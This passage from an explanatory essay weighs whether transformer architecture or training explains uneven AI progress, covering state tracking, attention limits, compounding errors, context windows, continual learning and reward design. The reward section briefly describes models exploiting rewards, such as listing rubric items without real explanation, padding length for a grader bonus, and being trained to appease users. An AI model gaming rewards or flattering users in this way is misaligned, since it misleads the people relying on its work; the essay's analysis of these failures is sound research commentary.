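Lee also gave ten models documents with up to 1,000 room swaps and told them not to run code. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol solved all five of the longest documents, while four other models solved none. The amount of reasoning generally grew with the number of swaps, roughly as the theory suggests:

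| Swaps | Sonnet 5.5: reasoning tokens (median) | Per swap | GPT-6.1 Sol: reasoning tokens (median) | Per swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3,092 | 31 | 2,389 | 24 |
| 300 | 9,037 | 30 | 8,169 | 27 |
| 1,000 | 27,661 | 28 | 15,534 | 16 |

A simple tool can do this work for the model. When the models only listed the swaps and a small program applied them, all seven that Lee tested both ways at 1,000 swaps solved every document. Sonnet's median time fell from 136 seconds to 10. An agent that can write and run code could do the same without help, so the limit matters less in software work than in a test without tools.

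### Networks that carry a state forward

A recurrent network updates a running state at each token, so its chain of dependent steps grows with the text. This makes it a natural comparison for the transformer. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduces StateBench, which has four levels of difficulty:

- Each variable keeps its initial value.
- A variable can get a new value, as in x = 4.
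- A variable can change relative to its old value, as in x = x + 5.
- Variables can swap values.

The researchers trained small models of both kinds on sequences of 8 to 256 changes. Transformers did not fully learn the swapping task even at those lengths. Gated DeltaNets, a type of recurrent network, did learn it, and one version still worked on sequences about ten times as long. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) found the same contrast when the swaps were written as computer code. This is good evidence that architecture affects this skill, because the weakness shrinks when the architecture changes.

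But a better architecture was not enough when the models learned from ordinary text. StateBench also tested Olmo 3 and a hybrid version that adds recurrent layers. Both have 7 billion weights and trained on the same collection of text. On the swapping task, neither did better than guessing at any length. In theory the hybrid could have learned the task, but its training evidently hadn't taught it to.

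Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna all did well on the two easier levels, but fell to chance on the two harder ones once inputs reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. One of those harder levels involves only changes like x = x + 5, which an idealised transformer can track in one pass at any length, so the theoretical limit can't explain all of these failures.

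Researchers are also trying to add recurrence to transformers. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) describes a design that feeds information back through an extra layer. That layer added 7% to the number of weights in the two-layer transformer tested on the swapping task. Such designs may reduce the need to write out every intermediate state, but success on swaps wouldn't show that the models explain things better or write better-organised software.

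### Looking up one fact through another

A different limit comes from how much information a layer can pass along. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) studies function composition, which means applying one lookup to the result of another. For example, a prompt might list everyone's mother and everyone's profession, then ask for the profession of John's mother.

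In a single layer, the position that produces the answer receives only a weighted summary of the list of professions. This summary is H(d + 1)p bits long, where H is the number of attention heads (separate attention calculations), d is how many numbers each head passes on, and p is the number of bits per number. An arbitrary lookup table with n entries takes n log₂ n bits to describe. If the summary is smaller than that, two different tables can produce the same summary, and the layer must give a wrong answer for at least one of them.

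For example, a layer with 8 heads, 64 numbers per head and 16 bits per number can pass on 8 × 65 × 16 = 8,320 bits. A table of 1,000 entries needs about 9,966 bits. The theorem implies an error rate of at least 5.5% on random tables and questions.

This result needs no unproved assumption, but it covers only transformers with one layer. Peng and colleagues point out that the same argument also applies to finding one person's birthplace in a long list, which real models with many layers do routinely. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) extends the argument to more layers by treating each one as a round of communication. It shows that a transformer with a fixed number of layers struggles to compose a chain of functions of corresponding length unless its layers get much wider as the input grows.

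Reasoning text helps here too. A model can write that John's mother is Helen and then look up Helen's profession. For long chains of lookups, Peng and colleagues proved that a single layer needs a number of reasoning tokens that grows at least in proportion to √(n/(Hdp)). Explanations and programs do contain chains of references, such as a pronoun that refers to an earlier phrase or a function that calls another. But most are short, and nobody has shown that they exceed what a large model can handle.

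### Letters hidden inside tokens

Some spelling mistakes have a simpler cause. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that tokens are often strings of several characters. If "garden" is one token, the model receives a single code rather than six letters. It can't read the letters off its input, but it can learn the spelling from other text, such as dictionaries and word games.

Tokenization makes it harder for a model to avoid a certain letter, put words in alphabetical order or keep every word under seven letters. It also complicates exact word limits, because a word may be one token or several. A model can get around the problem by spelling a word out with one token per letter. That may be why, in an earlier experiment, reasoning helped models use the letter q six times.

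Tokenization explains only some failures to follow instructions. The models in Vasileva's test could write the right number of paragraphs, but often failed when they also had to meet other constraints. The added constraints didn't change how text was divided into tokens, so something else must have caused those failures. Limited depth isn't a convincing explanation either, because counting paragraphs is easy for a threshold circuit and a model can check most constraints in parallel.

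### The skill that should have lagged

Models now prove famous conjectures, but experts still complain about their explanations. This suggests that fixed depth is not the main cause of uneven progress. If it were, research mathematics should be one of the weakest skills, because a proof can contain a long chain of deductions in which each step relies on earlier ones. Under a widely accepted assumption, no transformer can even decide in one pass whether a conclusion follows from a list of simple if-then rules when the list can be any length. Explaining a known result usually takes fewer dependent steps than proving a new one.

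Software doesn't fit the prediction well either. Working out what a program will do without running it can require tracking its state over many steps. StateBench examined short Python programs from a standard benchmark and found many in which changing a variable at almost any step could alter the result. But the clearest weakness in the software models write is its design, which requires judgement about future changes and doesn't obviously require thousands of steps in a fixed order.

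A defender of the architectural explanation could reply that models overcame the limit in mathematics because training taught them to write long, useful reasoning about it. When a model writes an explanation, the right next sentence may depend on what the reader already knows, which terms the text has defined and what it still has to cover. If the model hasn't worked these out in its reasoning text, it has to do so within one pass while writing the sentence, so the same limit could hurt explanation more than mathematics.

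That reply is plausible, but it attributes the difference between the skills to training, since the depth limit is the same for both and models learned to get around it in one of them. There is also some evidence that models can explain things much better without a change of architecture. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, reports that most or all of the papers in OpenAI's October release were hard to read, even for experts. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow asked Claude for a better-written version of one of them, the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, and got one. This is a single case, and nobody compared the two versions blind, but it suggests that at least some of the bad writing came from what the model was asked to produce.

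Researchers could test the reply by having one model write the same explanations with no reasoning text, with a little and with a lot, then asking readers to compare them without knowing which is which. If depth holds explanation back, extra reasoning should improve the explanations substantially, as it improved results when Lee's model combined two rearrangements. If it makes little difference, either depth isn't the problem or the model hasn't learned what to reason about.

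## Do word-by-word writing, limited context and fixed weights hold back long work?

Apart from its fixed depth, a transformer has three features that could matter more for long work than for short answers. It can't delete a token it has written, its context window is limited, and its weights normally stay fixed during use. Each feature causes real problems, but models now avoid many of them by checking their work, editing files and keeping notes.

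### Why small errors might ruin long texts

The AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in 2023 that models that write one token at a time are bound to fail at long outputs, because their errors compound. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, give the argument as a formula. If each token is wrong with probability e, and errors are independent, then

chance that all n tokens are right = (1 − e)ⁿ

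This has the same form as the product rule for constraints. A model that gets each token right 99.9% of the time would write 5,000 tokens (about 3,800 words) without a mistake only 0.7% of the time.

The formula treats every token as equally important, but writing "large" instead of "big" rarely does harm. Arbuzov and colleagues cite an estimate that about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text depend on distant context, which would be 450 tokens in a text of 5,000. If serious errors could occur only in those 450, the chance of avoiding them all would be 64%. The 64% is only illustrative, because the researchers combined other people's findings and did not measure error rates.

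The argument also depends on errors being final. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) makes this explicit in a theorem, which assumes that adding tokens never reduces the distance between a model's output and a reference answer. That may be true of a short answer with a wrong number in it, but not of reasoning text, where a model can detect a bad step and redo it, or of an agent that goes back and edits a file. In both cases, the mistake stays in the model's context but doesn't have to appear in the finished work.

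Suppose a 5,000-token text contains five errors on average, and each round of checking fixes 80% of the remaining errors and adds none. The chance that the text has no errors rises from 0.7% to 37% after one round, 82% after two and 96% after three. Real checks work less well if the model overlooks the same mistake every time, so an independent check such as a compiler or a proof checker is especially valuable. In the rewrite of Bun, one error per thousand lines would have left about 535 errors, but the engineer could find many of them with automatic checks.

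### How step accuracy limits task length

The same arithmetic makes small improvements in accuracy very valuable. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to give the length of task that a model can complete:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

Here H is the number of steps, p is the chance of getting each step right, and s is the required success rate. When s = 0.5, a model with 99% accuracy per step can complete about 69 steps, and one with 99.9% accuracy can complete about 693.

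The effect of that improvement on test scores depends heavily on the length of the tasks:

| Steps in the task | Success at 99% per step | Success at 99.9% per step | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 99.0% | 8.6 |
| 100 | 36.6% | 90.5% | 53.9 |
| 1,000 | under 0.1% | 36.8% | 36.8 |
| 10,000 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.0 |

The model improved equally at every step, yet its score rose sharply on 100-step tasks and didn't change on 10,000-step tasks. If proofs, programs and explanations need different numbers of correct steps, the same improvement per step can raise their scores at very different rates.

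But ordinary work doesn't follow the formula closely. In the MIT study of workplace tasks, success fell only gradually as tasks got longer. If tasks that took ten times as long had ten times as many steps, the formula would predict a fall in the success rate from 60% to 0.6%. Either longer tasks don't contain proportionally more chances to fail, or many of their errors are harmless or easy to fix.

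### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested how well models carry out many steps in a row, using a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a list of common words, each with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. When the models answered without writing out their reasoning, nearly all of them got the first total right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time.

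Accuracy on each turn also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers put wrong totals into the record of earlier turns. The more wrong totals the record contained, the more mistakes a model made at turn 100. With an error-free record, the largest models were almost perfect at that turn, so length alone was no longer much of a problem for them. They still did worse when the record contained mistakes.

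Errors are therefore not independent, so long tasks can be harder than the simple formula predicts. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern on repetitive tasks. Models completed short sequences almost perfectly, but beyond a certain length their success rate fell to zero faster than it would if errors were independent.

In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, earlier mistakes had no effect on models that wrote out their reasoning. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did just as well at turn 100 when every previous total was wrong. Reasoning also let models complete far more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even four steps without it, while R1, the version trained to reason, completed more than 100.

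At a required 80% accuracy, GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps in one turn, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5's accuracy per step would be about 99.99% and Claude's about 99.95%, so a difference of 0.04 percentage points would account for a fivefold difference in the number of steps.

These models are from 2025, and the results are stronger evidence about training and reasoning than about a permanent limit. Sinha and colleagues describe their findings as observations about current models, not inherent properties of transformers. One result hints that architecture matters. Qwen3-Next, which combines attention with recurrent layers, did better than larger models that use only standard attention, though its training may also have helped.

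### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025) started a widely followed argument about whether models that write reasoning text really reason. The researchers tested models on puzzles that get harder as pieces are added, such as moving a stack of disks between pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Standard models matched or beat reasoning models on small puzzles, reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both scored zero on large ones. The paper presents the failure on large puzzles as a fundamental limitation.

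*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply published the same month, attributed the failures to the tests. (Its acknowledgements credit Claude Opus with most of the writing.) It argued that some puzzles had no solution, that models could run out of space to write their answers, and that the length of a solution is a poor measure of its difficulty. The disk puzzle illustrates the last two points. The procedure is simple, but n disks need at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. For 15 disks that is 32,767 moves, or about 328,000 tokens at ten tokens a move, which is more than the context window of many models.

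Sinha and colleagues point out that the models followed the right procedure for many moves before making a mistake, so the failure was apparently in carrying out the procedure rather than in finding it. Even a constant error rate can cause the success rate to collapse suddenly, because every extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. At 99.9% accuracy per move, a model would solve the puzzle 88% of the time with seven disks, 36% with ten and 1.7% with twelve.

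This calculation shows that a fall to zero on larger puzzles is weak evidence that a model can't reason. It doesn't prove that slips caused all the failures, especially on puzzles without such a simple procedure. The length at which models fail has also increased. Some newer models tracked 1,000 room swaps without a mistake in Lee's test.

### Planning ahead while writing one word at a time

A model that writes one word at a time can still plan ahead, which makes writing in one direction less of a handicap. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) tested this with rhyming poetry. Claude 3.5 Haiku received a line ending in "grab it" and wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The model's internal state already represented "rabbit" before it began the second line, although the researchers had expected it to look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

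They then changed that state. When they suppressed the "rabbit" concept, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. The planned word therefore affected the words before it as well as the ending. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only part of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

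This evidence also came from a small number of examples in one private model. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) used a simpler method on 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. At the end of a poem's first line, they shifted the model's internal state towards a different rhyme. Nearly all the models then used the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed correctly.

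To test whether models prepare for a rhyme by the middle of a line, the researchers removed the first line and the final word, then asked the model to fill in that word. All the models produced the original rhyme more often than chance, even without the line it had to rhyme with. Planning also affected answers to questions, where pushing a model towards a noun that starts with a vowel made it more likely to write "an" first.

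These experiments cover plans of about one line, so they don't show that a model can plan a chapter in its internal state. But the model doesn't have to, because it can write an outline first and follow it.

Writing in one direction probably limits long explanation more than the other two skills, especially when a model writes its answer without drafting it first. If page two should have defined a term but didn't, a model that has reached page ten can only add the definition late. Exact rules for the whole text, such as a fixed number of sentences, cause similar problems. Agents that write software usually edit files and run tests, so these problems affect them less. But the ability to revise isn't enough if a model can't identify what needs revising, as happened with Mollick's poetry course.

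### How attention spreads over a long input

Attention calculates its weights from a relevance score for each token in the context:

weight of a token = e^(its score) / (sum of e^(score) over all tokens)

Suppose one token contains the needed fact and scores 10 points higher than each of the others. With 1,000 other tokens, it gets 96% of the attention weight. With 100,000 it gets 18%, and with a million it gets 2%. Training can reduce the problem, since a score difference of about 17 would restore the 96% even with a million other tokens. But the model has to learn to separate the useful token from many more others, some of which may also look relevant.

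*The Efficiency Frontier* (2026) lists this dilution of attention among the known problems with long inputs, along with distracting passages and the "lost in the middle" effect, in which models make less use of information from the middle of a text. Standard attention also requires a lot of computation, because it compares every token with all the earlier ones. Reading 10,000 tokens takes about 50 million comparisons for each attention calculation, while reading a million takes about 500 billion.

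### Usable context is shorter than the advertised window

A model that accepts a long input can't necessarily use all of it well. *LooGLE v2* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1, which accepts a million tokens, did noticeably worse on inputs longer than 128,000 tokens. GPT-4.1 is old now, but newer models have similar trouble with some tasks, such as the harder levels of StateBench.

Failing to find the right passage explains only part of the drop in accuracy on long inputs. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that accuracy fell as inputs got longer, even when models could retrieve all the relevant information and the researchers had removed all distractions. The study covered only five models and four tasks.

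*CL-bench* (2026), which tests whether models can learn from supplied material, found that every model did worse as the material got longer, whether it used a little reasoning or a lot. Longer material can also be harder in other ways, so length may not explain the whole decline. More reasoning made little difference for inputs under 4,000 tokens but helped more of the models with long inputs.

Training on longer texts is only a partial solution, because it may reduce performance on short ones. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) found that as the training window grew, models at first got better at predicting text and answering questions, then got worse. The decline typically began when the window was 15 to 32 times as long as the average test text, or 3,000 to 6,400 tokens for texts averaging 200.

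### Working with a short context

Models may not need all of a long task in context at once. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) note in *You don't need long context* that some current context windows can hold *War and Peace*, which is about 753,000 tokens. They tested whether Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol could do long tasks with far less context. When the conversation reached a limit, often between 12,000 and 36,000 tokens, the model wrote a summary and continued from it in a new conversation.

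Across six benchmarks, this changed Opus's accuracy by between −3.7 and +5.6 percentage points, and GPT's by between −3.3 and +4.4. For each model, no more than five of the 22 settings cost over two points. The researchers then went further and started a new conversation after every single action:

| Model and benchmark | Full history | New context after every action |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, SWE-bench Verified | 70.0% | 70.2% |
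| Claude Opus 4.5, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 47.2% | 51.8% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol, SWE-bench Verified | 84.4% | 82.4% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87.6% | 84.3% |

Many of these tasks were not very long. Half of GPT's runs on SWE-bench Verified never exceeded 18,000 tokens even with the full history. The scores are also weak evidence about design, because the benchmark tests whether small changes work.

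Belcak and colleagues put long documents in files and let the model read or search the parts it needed. GPT 5.6 Sol scored 1.0 to 30.9 points higher this way than when it received the whole text. Opus ranged from 0.4 points worse to 40.0 better, though some of the documents were longer than its 200,000-token window. Part of the gain may come from the search tools themselves, which are very useful for finding or counting items.

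Summaries lose information. Belcak and colleagues give the example of an agent that records coin tosses. However good it is, a summary of fixed length can't preserve every toss as the tosses accumulate. A saved log would let the agent look up any toss, but only if it knows that it needs to look.

A limited context could slow all three skills. A summary may leave out an instruction from early in a conversation, and the model can't follow it if nothing in the context prompts a search for it. In a long explanation, the model may lose track of what it has already explained. Software is easier in this respect because the code is in files, and models can find functions by name. At ten tokens a line, Bun's original code would be more than five million tokens, about five times the largest window that Belcak and colleagues list, yet Claude converted it. Judging the design of a large program may be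 harder, because the relevant fact could be a pattern across hundreds of files that no single search will find.

### Does a model learn on the job?

A person who joins a company usually gets better at the work over several months, but a language model with fixed weights starts every new conversation with the same abilities. In June 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called this lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem". *Teaching AI to learn*, from the news site Transformer, reports that OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever later agreed, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more optimistic.

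Mowshowitz's reply, *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, discusses two of Patel's examples. A model may pick up someone's writing style during a session and lose it when the session ends. A coding agent may undo a carefully developed optimization because its summary left out the reason for it. Mowshowitz argues that people can fix much of this by choosing what to put in the context.

Updating the weights after every conversation would be risky. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) explains that training on new data can overwrite what a model already does well, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The damage grows with the size of the change to the model. Training also takes longer for unfamiliar facts than for knowledge the model already has.

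The alternative is to keep the weights fixed and save what the model learns as text. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, a forum post, argues that long context, good summaries and detailed documentation could largely replace weight updates. *Learning on the Job* (2026) reports that agents with fixed weights can learn from the feedback they receive during ordinary work.

### How much models gain from experience

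*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures how much experience helps models. In one of its six areas, a model answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure table names. It scores higher if it uses fewer exploratory queries, so it benefits from remembering what it has found. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and change formats, which makes some of that knowledge wrong.

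They compared each model with a copy that began every question afresh:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If a model scores 60 without experience and 70 with it, and the maximum is 100, the gain is 25%. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its past work kept in context, gained 25.4% on average. A common failure was to form a wrong belief early and keep it despite feedback. It is hard to say how poor this result is, because the formula compares models with a perfect score rather than with what a person would learn from the same experience.

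Dedicated memory systems did not help much. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 25.4% with plain context and 18.2% when it kept its own notes. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with plain context, 7.8% with notes, and 20.2% with Mem0, a system that extracts and retrieves memories automatically. Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context beats dedicated memory, but Mem0 did about as well as plain context for GPT-5.4.

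In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing the weights would work better. They gave a model with 9 billion weights a series of related tasks in each of four settings: a code repository, a set of apps, a simulated laboratory and a database. They scored the model on each task before it could learn from that task.

| Method | Average success |
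|---|---|
| No learning | 28.8% |
| Reinforcement learning on past attempts | 37.0% |
| Past attempts kept in context | 49.4% |
| Both | 51.6% |

Keeping experience in context helped much more than changing the weights, and doing both added only a little. This is the best evidence here that fixed weights aren't the main obstacle over a few dozen tasks. The result may not hold over months of work, when experience no longer fits in the context. In the database setting, which had 44 tasks instead of about 22, reinforcement learning alone did slightly better than the best context method (33.1% versus 32.7%), but the difference is too small to mean much.

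Changing the weights also taught the model something different. With past attempts in context, it spent less time looking up how the code or apps worked, but it also skipped useful checks. In one run's final database task, it submitted all 16 attempts without running an exploratory query, while the original model always ran one first. Adding reinforcement learning brought back much of the checking in later tasks. The model seems to have learned about the environment from past attempts and learned to use that knowledge better from rewards.

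The experiment updated a small set of weights added to an ordinary kind of language model, so fixed weights are partly a choice about how to run a model, not a strict consequence of its architecture. Fixed weights are most likely to hold back work that depends on long experience with particular people or projects. For example, a tutor needs to learn which explanations confuse a certain student, and a programmer needs to remember why a project was designed the way it was. A user's stated preferences are easier to save because they usually fit in a short note. A research proof can also depend on months of work, but its problem and definitions stay the same, and the model can write down most of what it learns.

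## Does training explain the uneven gains better than architecture does?

Training explains more of the unevenness than architecture does, at least for explanation, design and instruction-following. Developers can easily reward a model millions of times for correct answers in mathematics, but they have no equally good reward for a clear explanation. However, the evidence is lopsided because most controlled experiments change only a model's training, which is much easier to change than its architecture.

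### Why a right answer is cheap to reward

Reinforcement learning requires grading a huge number of answers. In Huan and colleagues' controlled experiment, the model wrote 16 answers to each of about 47,000 mathematics problems, or about 750,000 answers in one pass through the data. A program can compare each final answer with the known one almost instantly. But *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts took about 5 to 15 minutes to rate a short philosophical argument. At ten minutes each, 750,000 ratings would take 125,000 hours, or more than 60 years of full-time work.

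Some work also takes too long to evaluate. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the example of choosing a new research direction. Nobody may know for months whether the choice was good, and even then the result depends on many other things.

The marker's accuracy matters as well as its cost, especially when a model rarely succeeds. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 1% of its attempts, and the marker accepts every right answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, 100 right answers and 495 wrong ones pass, so 83% of the rewards go to wrong answers. If the model succeeded half the time, the same marker would give fewer than 5% of its rewards to wrong answers. An unreliable marker can therefore still improve a model at tasks it already does fairly well, but it works poorly for tasks the model can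 rarely do.

Even in mathematics, the automatic reward covers only part of the work. Comparing final answers can reward a solution that reached the right number through bad reasoning. A proof checker catches bad reasoning by testing every step, but it still accepts needlessly complicated proofs. Software tests likewise pass working code even if it is badly designed. Training on these rewards alone would therefore probably produce correct proofs that are hard to read and working code that needs revision, which is roughly what Cohn and METR's maintainers describe.

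### Rewards for work that no program can check

A reward model is one substitute for an exact check. People compare pairs of answers to the same request, and training adjusts the reward model's scores to fit their choices, usually with this formula:

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. A one-point lead for A means a 73% chance that people prefer it, and a two-point lead means 88%. Once trained, the reward model can score any number of new answers without more human work.

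A written rubric makes the standard explicit. An expert lists what a good answer to a particular request should contain and gives each item a weight. Another model then checks the items one by one:

reward = (total weight of the items met) / (total weight of all items)

A rubric for Gowers's discovery about repeated differences of cubes might give 4 points for stating the general rule, 4 for a correct reason and 2 for a worked example. An answer with the rule and the example but no reason would get 6 of the 10 points, for a score of 0.6. Developers can also skip the rubric and ask a model for one overall score, which saves the expert's time but makes the score depend more on the model's judgment.

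Good rubrics take a lot of work, but mostly at the start. The maintainers who wrote FrontierCode's 150 tasks spent over 40 hours on each, or more than 6,000 hours in total. After that, the grader can mark as many attempts as a developer can afford to run. Some work is therefore hard to check partly because nobody has yet put in the time to write a good rubric for it.

A model can learn to exploit any of these rewards, for example by mentioning every item in a rubric without explaining any of them well. Rewards based on human approval are particularly risky for judgement. Cooper and colleagues point out that a more capable model may judge arguments worse than a less capable one if its developer trained it harder to appease users.

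Random mistakes by a grader do less harm than consistent ones. Suppose a model writes 16 answers and keeps the one with the highest score. If quality and scores both follow a bell curve, the expected quality of that answer is

1.77 × (correlation between score and quality)

standard deviations above average. A perfect grader gains 1.77 standard deviations, and one with a correlation of 0.85 still gains 1.50. But if the grader also adds a fixed bonus for every extra 500 words, the model can collect that bonus indefinitely by writing more, while real improvements get harder to find. Long training then tends to favour length.

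Experiments with these softer rewards show real gains, but their size is uncertain. Yin and colleagues greatly improved a small model's AlpacaEval results by using a reward model in chat training. But a model also scored that test, so some of the gain may reflect preferences that the two models share. Pyatkin and colleagues' work on constraints shows that softer rewards can also offset the side effects of exact ones.

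### Marking an argument when experts dispute the conclusion

A rubric for an explanation can at least include facts that everyone accepts. Cooper and colleagues wanted to improve models on "conceptual" questions, such as whether utilitarianism is the right moral theory, which have no known answer and no agreed method for finding one. So they had experts rate individual arguments, because people who disagree about a conclusion can often agree on whether a particular objection to it is good.

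One entry in their dataset is an argument that facts alone can imply a moral duty:

- Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
- All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true.
- Therefore, Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The first premise only describes what Dahlia believes, so it is a mistake to object that it already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this objection overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1. A better objection is that the second premise contains the moral claim, because it implies that people ought to do whatever Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The experts rated that objection between 0.95 and 1.

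Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, rated the bad objection 0.9 for strength and 1.0 for correctness. It wrote that the premise describes a belief, which is why the objection fails, but still accepted the objection.

The researchers score a model by comparing its ranking of objections to a text with an expert's. For each pair that the model puts in the wrong order, they add the difference between the expert's two ratings to a total, then divide that total by the number of pairs to get the error. If the expert's ratings are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, swapping the top two gives an error of 0.4/3, or 0.13, while reversing the order gives 0.53. The measure doesn't require agreement about the conclusion, so in principle a developer could turn it into a reward.

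The dataset would be risky to train on, however. Model-written objections in it are disproportionately weak, while long ones by the researchers are almost always strong. A model could therefore score well by recognising who wrote an objection, without judging its quality. Emery Cooper rated almost all the objections, so a model trained on them might also learn one philosopher's views along with general standards of argument.

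Epoch AI describes a version of the dataset, called LMCA, with 1,461 arguments and 2,140 expert ratings, so at least 782 of the arguments, more than half, have only one rating. Epoch's chart uses a simpler score, 100 times the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average. The dataset's creators estimate that the highest achievable score is about 85, because even experts don't agree perfectly. General leniency doesn't affect the correlation, so a model that rated every argument 0.1 too high would not score lower.

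Generally more capable models also did better on Cooper and colleagues' tests, which suggests that judgement depends partly on the common factor. But writing out reasoning did not usually help, which is evidence against limited network depth being the main obstacle.

The researchers describe Opus 4's error as typical because the model reached a wrong conclusion without much thought. Worked examples in the prompt, among other methods, made models reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these failures. The examples didn't change the weights, so the models could already reason better than they normally did. Training plausibly explains the difference. A model learns which kinds of extra work help in mathematics from problems with checkable answers, but it has had few comparable rewards for knowing when to doubt a persuasive objection. These results date from September 2025, and newer models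 may have learned to use reasoning text better on such questions.

### METR's tests of judgement

METR included judgement in its November 2026 tests of abilities relevant to AI research. In the report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, the models rated philosophical arguments and, as Newsroom America reports, fell short of human performance.

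The philosophical task is probably LMCA. METR used that dataset to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release (METR, 2026) and Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later (METR, 2026). If so, models fell short of a small group of people who shared a detailed rubric and discussed their larger disagreements, which makes them a demanding standard.

Press accounts of the evaluation designs differ. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff did not consider a single design useful, while *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that none was good enough for METR to use. Both also report METR's own, more favourable ratings, which put newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task and models from a year ago "clearly below the bar". These accounts may be compatible, since a design could just clear a minimum standard without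 being worth adopting, but "not useful" alone leaves out the improvement over the year.

That improvement makes a fixed architectural limit less likely, unless developers also changed their architectures in ways they haven't published. It doesn't show whether judgement is improving as fast as mathematics. METR had only a few judgement tasks, and its researcher Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify" (quoted by Faisal).

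### A puzzle solver that fails on the easiest boards

It is easier to find the cause of a failure in a small network trained from scratch, because its builder knows all its training data. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a GPT, a kind of transformer, to solve the 15 puzzle. The puzzle has 15 numbered tiles and one empty square in a four-by-four grid, and the player slides tiles into the empty square until they are in order.

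Bhatia generated a million random boards and had a fixed algorithm solve each one. Each training example listed the starting board in 16 tokens, the tile moved at each step, and a full stop. The network learned to predict the next token, as a language model does with text. Of 3,000 new boards, it solved 2,996 with exactly the algorithm's moves and two more by another route.

Then Bhatia gave the network a board one move from the solution. It made a few wrong moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that couldn't move. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to write the full stop. It gave its wrong opening moves a probability of over 97%, so the probabilities would not have warned a user of the mistakes.

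Easy boards are rare among random ones. The puzzle has about 10.5 trillion solvable arrangements, and only three of them are solved or one move from solved. The chance that a million random boards include any of those three is about one in 3.5 million. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so the training set probably contained no starting board that close.

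But the network's training had included the last move about a million times, since every solution passes through a board one move from the end. That board always came after a long list of earlier moves, never as a starting board. The network apparently learned what to do at each point in the kind of text it was trained on, without learning a general rule it could apply to any board.

This is good evidence that a gap in the training data can make a model's abilities uneven. A lack of layers or context is an unlikely cause, because the same network handles much harder boards with longer solutions. Architecture may still play a part, since another kind of network might have learned the general rule from the same million solutions. To separate the effects of data and architecture, a researcher could retrain the same network with easy boards added, and train a recurrent network on the original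 set.

We also can't tell from the puzzle how common such gaps are in large models, whose training text is far more varied. Gowers suggests a possible example in published proofs, which rarely show a mathematician giving up on a bad idea.

### What each explanation predicts

If the transformer's design causes the uneven gains, every transformer should lag on the same skills, and new training should help little. If training causes them, models from different developers should have different strengths, and a weak skill should improve once developers reward it or supply good examples.

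Many models share some weaknesses, such as the weak planning found in the study of cognitive profiles, but similar training could produce that pattern as easily as a shared architecture could.

A common architecture makes it harder to explain differences between developers' models, such as Epoch's "Claudiness" and the opposite trends in code structure for OpenAI and Anthropic models on SlopCodeBench. But the leading developers keep the details of their architectures secret, so variations on the transformer could still cause some of these differences.

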